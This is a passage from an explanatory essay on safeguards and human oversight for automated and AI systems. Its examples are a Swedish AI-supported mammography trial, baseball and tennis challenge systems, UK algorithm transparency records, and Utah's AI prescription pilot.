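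Engineers also face the problem of trust when they give a machine more independence. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April of that year. One, a consultant on underwater vehicles, said that people come to trust a system as its builders make it more robust "step by step". His customers wanted an operator to press a button and have the vehicle complete a mission by itself. He thought this had to be broken down into something like 250 parts, each needing serious attention.

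He also described engineers who extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. He concluded only that the engineers should have tested it again, not that autonomy was a mistake. Utah's written approvals make it harder for a company to skip a stage in this way.

Another interviewee, who works on scheduling airline crews, found AI most valuable where people learn within seconds whether its answer worked. In the Utah pilot program, feedback slows as the program advances. In the second stage, a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before a physician sees the case.

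### A second reader for mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there tested whether AI could take over much of the second radiologist's work. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to call a woman back, so the AI mainly determined how many radiologists read her mammogram.

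The main worry was that using fewer human readers would lead to more missed cancers. Most earlier studies had used old images from patients whose diagnoses doctors already knew. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that researchers had to follow patients over time to learn whether AI made a difference to those patients. The Swedish team therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The counts below come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

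| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interim results had already shown a 44% reduction in reading. If 1,000 mammograms normally need 2,000 readings, that leaves about 1,120.

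Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives a 95% range from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the range falls just below that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that screening with far fewer readings didn't lead to many more missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI prevented any.

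Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, these numbers should have been about equal, apart from chance. So most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or never caused trouble. Finding cancers early that would have appeared later may save lives, but finding ones that would never have caused trouble leads to unnecessary treatment.

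This affects the headline comparison of 80.5% with 73.8%. If AI had found only 11 extra cancers, all of which would otherwise have become interval cancers, screening would have found about 77% of cancers.

Still, this is much better evidence than most automated systems have. The researchers tested radiologists and AI working together, so the results include any tendency of radiologists to follow the AI's mistakes. One drawback is that women with low scores lose a second human reader. If the AI and the only radiologist overlook the same tumour, nobody else will look for it until the next screening or until it causes symptoms.

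The result may not hold in other countries. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian company that makes AI for radiology, pointed out that India has no national screening programme and that image quality varies greatly between its hospitals. England is running its own trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With a similar design and similar cancer rates, a trial of that size would be just large enough to distinguish a 12% fall in interval cancers from chance.

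### Challenges in baseball and tennis

Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls for the 2026 season. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call immediately, without help from the dugout, and a camera system then decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call.

This design addresses doubts about the umpire rather than the machine. But before the league could use a machine to settle calls, it had to define a strike exactly. Umpires had judged the top and bottom of the strike zone from the batter's stance. The system uses a rectangle as wide as home plate, with its bottom at 27% of the batter's height and its top at 53.5%. Players can dispute those percentages, but they know what the system measures.

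In a trial during spring training in 2025, players won 617 of 1,182 challenges, or 52%. Players made about four challenges a game, and each took about 14 seconds, so challenges took less than a minute per game.

Challenges leave most of an umpire's mistakes uncorrected. Umpires get about 94% of ball and strike calls right, so if batters let about 150 pitches go by in a game, the umpire gets about nine wrong. Players' challenges in the trial corrected about two of those. Players could save their challenges for the calls that mattered most, but a machine that called every pitch would have corrected nearly all nine.

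The league had tested full automation in the minor leagues. Players strongly preferred challenges, and the commissioner, Rob Manfred, said this was a key factor in the league's choice. Full automation would also have made one of the catcher's skills worthless, since a good catcher can make a borderline pitch look like a strike. The league gave up some accuracy for a system that players would accept, which seems reasonable when the worst a mistake can do is lose a game.

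Wimbledon let players challenge line calls from 2007, and in 2025 it replaced the line judges with electronic calls on every ball. Players no longer had to ration their challenges, but they also could no longer contest a call, even though the system still had a small measurement error that its animations do not show.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game at Wimbledon when her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a ball that landed clearly out. The electronic line-calling system made no call. The umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she won the match. The club later explained that an operator had mistakenly switched off ball tracking on part of the court. The system missed three calls there, two of which the umpire made himself.

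The umpire was supposed to be the backup, but nobody had told him that the tracking was off. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he too had seen the ball land out. Perhaps an official who rarely has to call a line hesitates to trust what he saw when the system makes no call. Under the old arrangement, a line judge would normally have called the ball out whether or not the cameras were working.

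Wimbledon responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, which made the system safer, at least against the same mistake. Two days later, the system wrongly called "fault" in the middle of a rally because it had not registered the start of the point.

### Public records and appeals

A person who applies for a benefit or a government job may not know that software had any part in the decision. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study commissioned by the British government, the research firm BritainThinks asked members of the public what they would want to know about such software. The 32 people who completed the research wanted above all to know what the algorithm did, why the government was using it, and how to ask a question or find out more.

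Participants thought everything else should be public too, including the data, the risks and the human oversight, but they didn't expect to read it unless something went wrong. They assumed journalists and researchers would examine it for them. BritainThinks concluded that simply publishing information was unlikely to affect trust much, because few people would look for it, and that signs and letters would have more effect, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. The group was small and the researchers chose it for variety, so the findings are useful suggestions but don't measure public opinion.

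Later that year the government published a standard for algorithm records, with a short description for the public and a longer one for specialists. This is close to what participants had designed. In February 2024 the government said that its central departments would have to publish these records, but by January 2025 only 33 were online. *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a new report that found the public wants more insight into how governments are using AI.

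A record takes officials some time to write, but it doesn't change who makes a decision. It protects people only if somebody finds a problem in it and can make the department fix it. A letter about an individual decision is more useful to the person who receives it, because she can appeal.

Appeals correct only the cases that people bring. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and 5% of those claimants appeal. If they all win, 950 mistakes remain. A clear letter might raise the share to 20%, which would leave 800. The agency would correct many more mistakes by treating the first 50 successful appeals as a sign of a fault and rechecking every refusal. Australian officials had this kind of warning when a tribunal member ruled against Robodebt, but they continued the scheme.

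### Telling protection from reassurance

One test of whether a feature protects people is what it would change when the machine gets a decision wrong. In Utah, each acne prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it. The name alone would not stop a bad prescription, but it may reassure patients who assume that the clinician looked at their case. In the later stages, often no clinician would have done so by the time patients collect the medicine.

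Other terms add safeguards beyond the clinician's name. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm that its software causes and requires the company to self-insure or buy coverage. An injured patient therefore has someone to sue, and the company has a financial reason to prevent injuries. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the prescription record also shows that AI initiated the prescription. This could prompt a pharmacist to check an unusual prescription more carefully.

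The agreement also says that the state doesn't endorse the app, and it bars Nolla from implying otherwise. But Nolla may still state facts, including that Utah authorised the pilot. People respond strongly to official approval in experiments, so some patients will probably take Utah's permission to test the app as evidence that it has passed a test.

Some of the most useful protections are invisible to the public. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that when AI writes both a program and its safeguards, a separate AI system should write each, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own code. A designer at a renewable energy company advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it." Boxing it in and proving it would make a system safer, but not mentioning it would deny people what the British participants wanted to know first, which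 was whether AI was being used.
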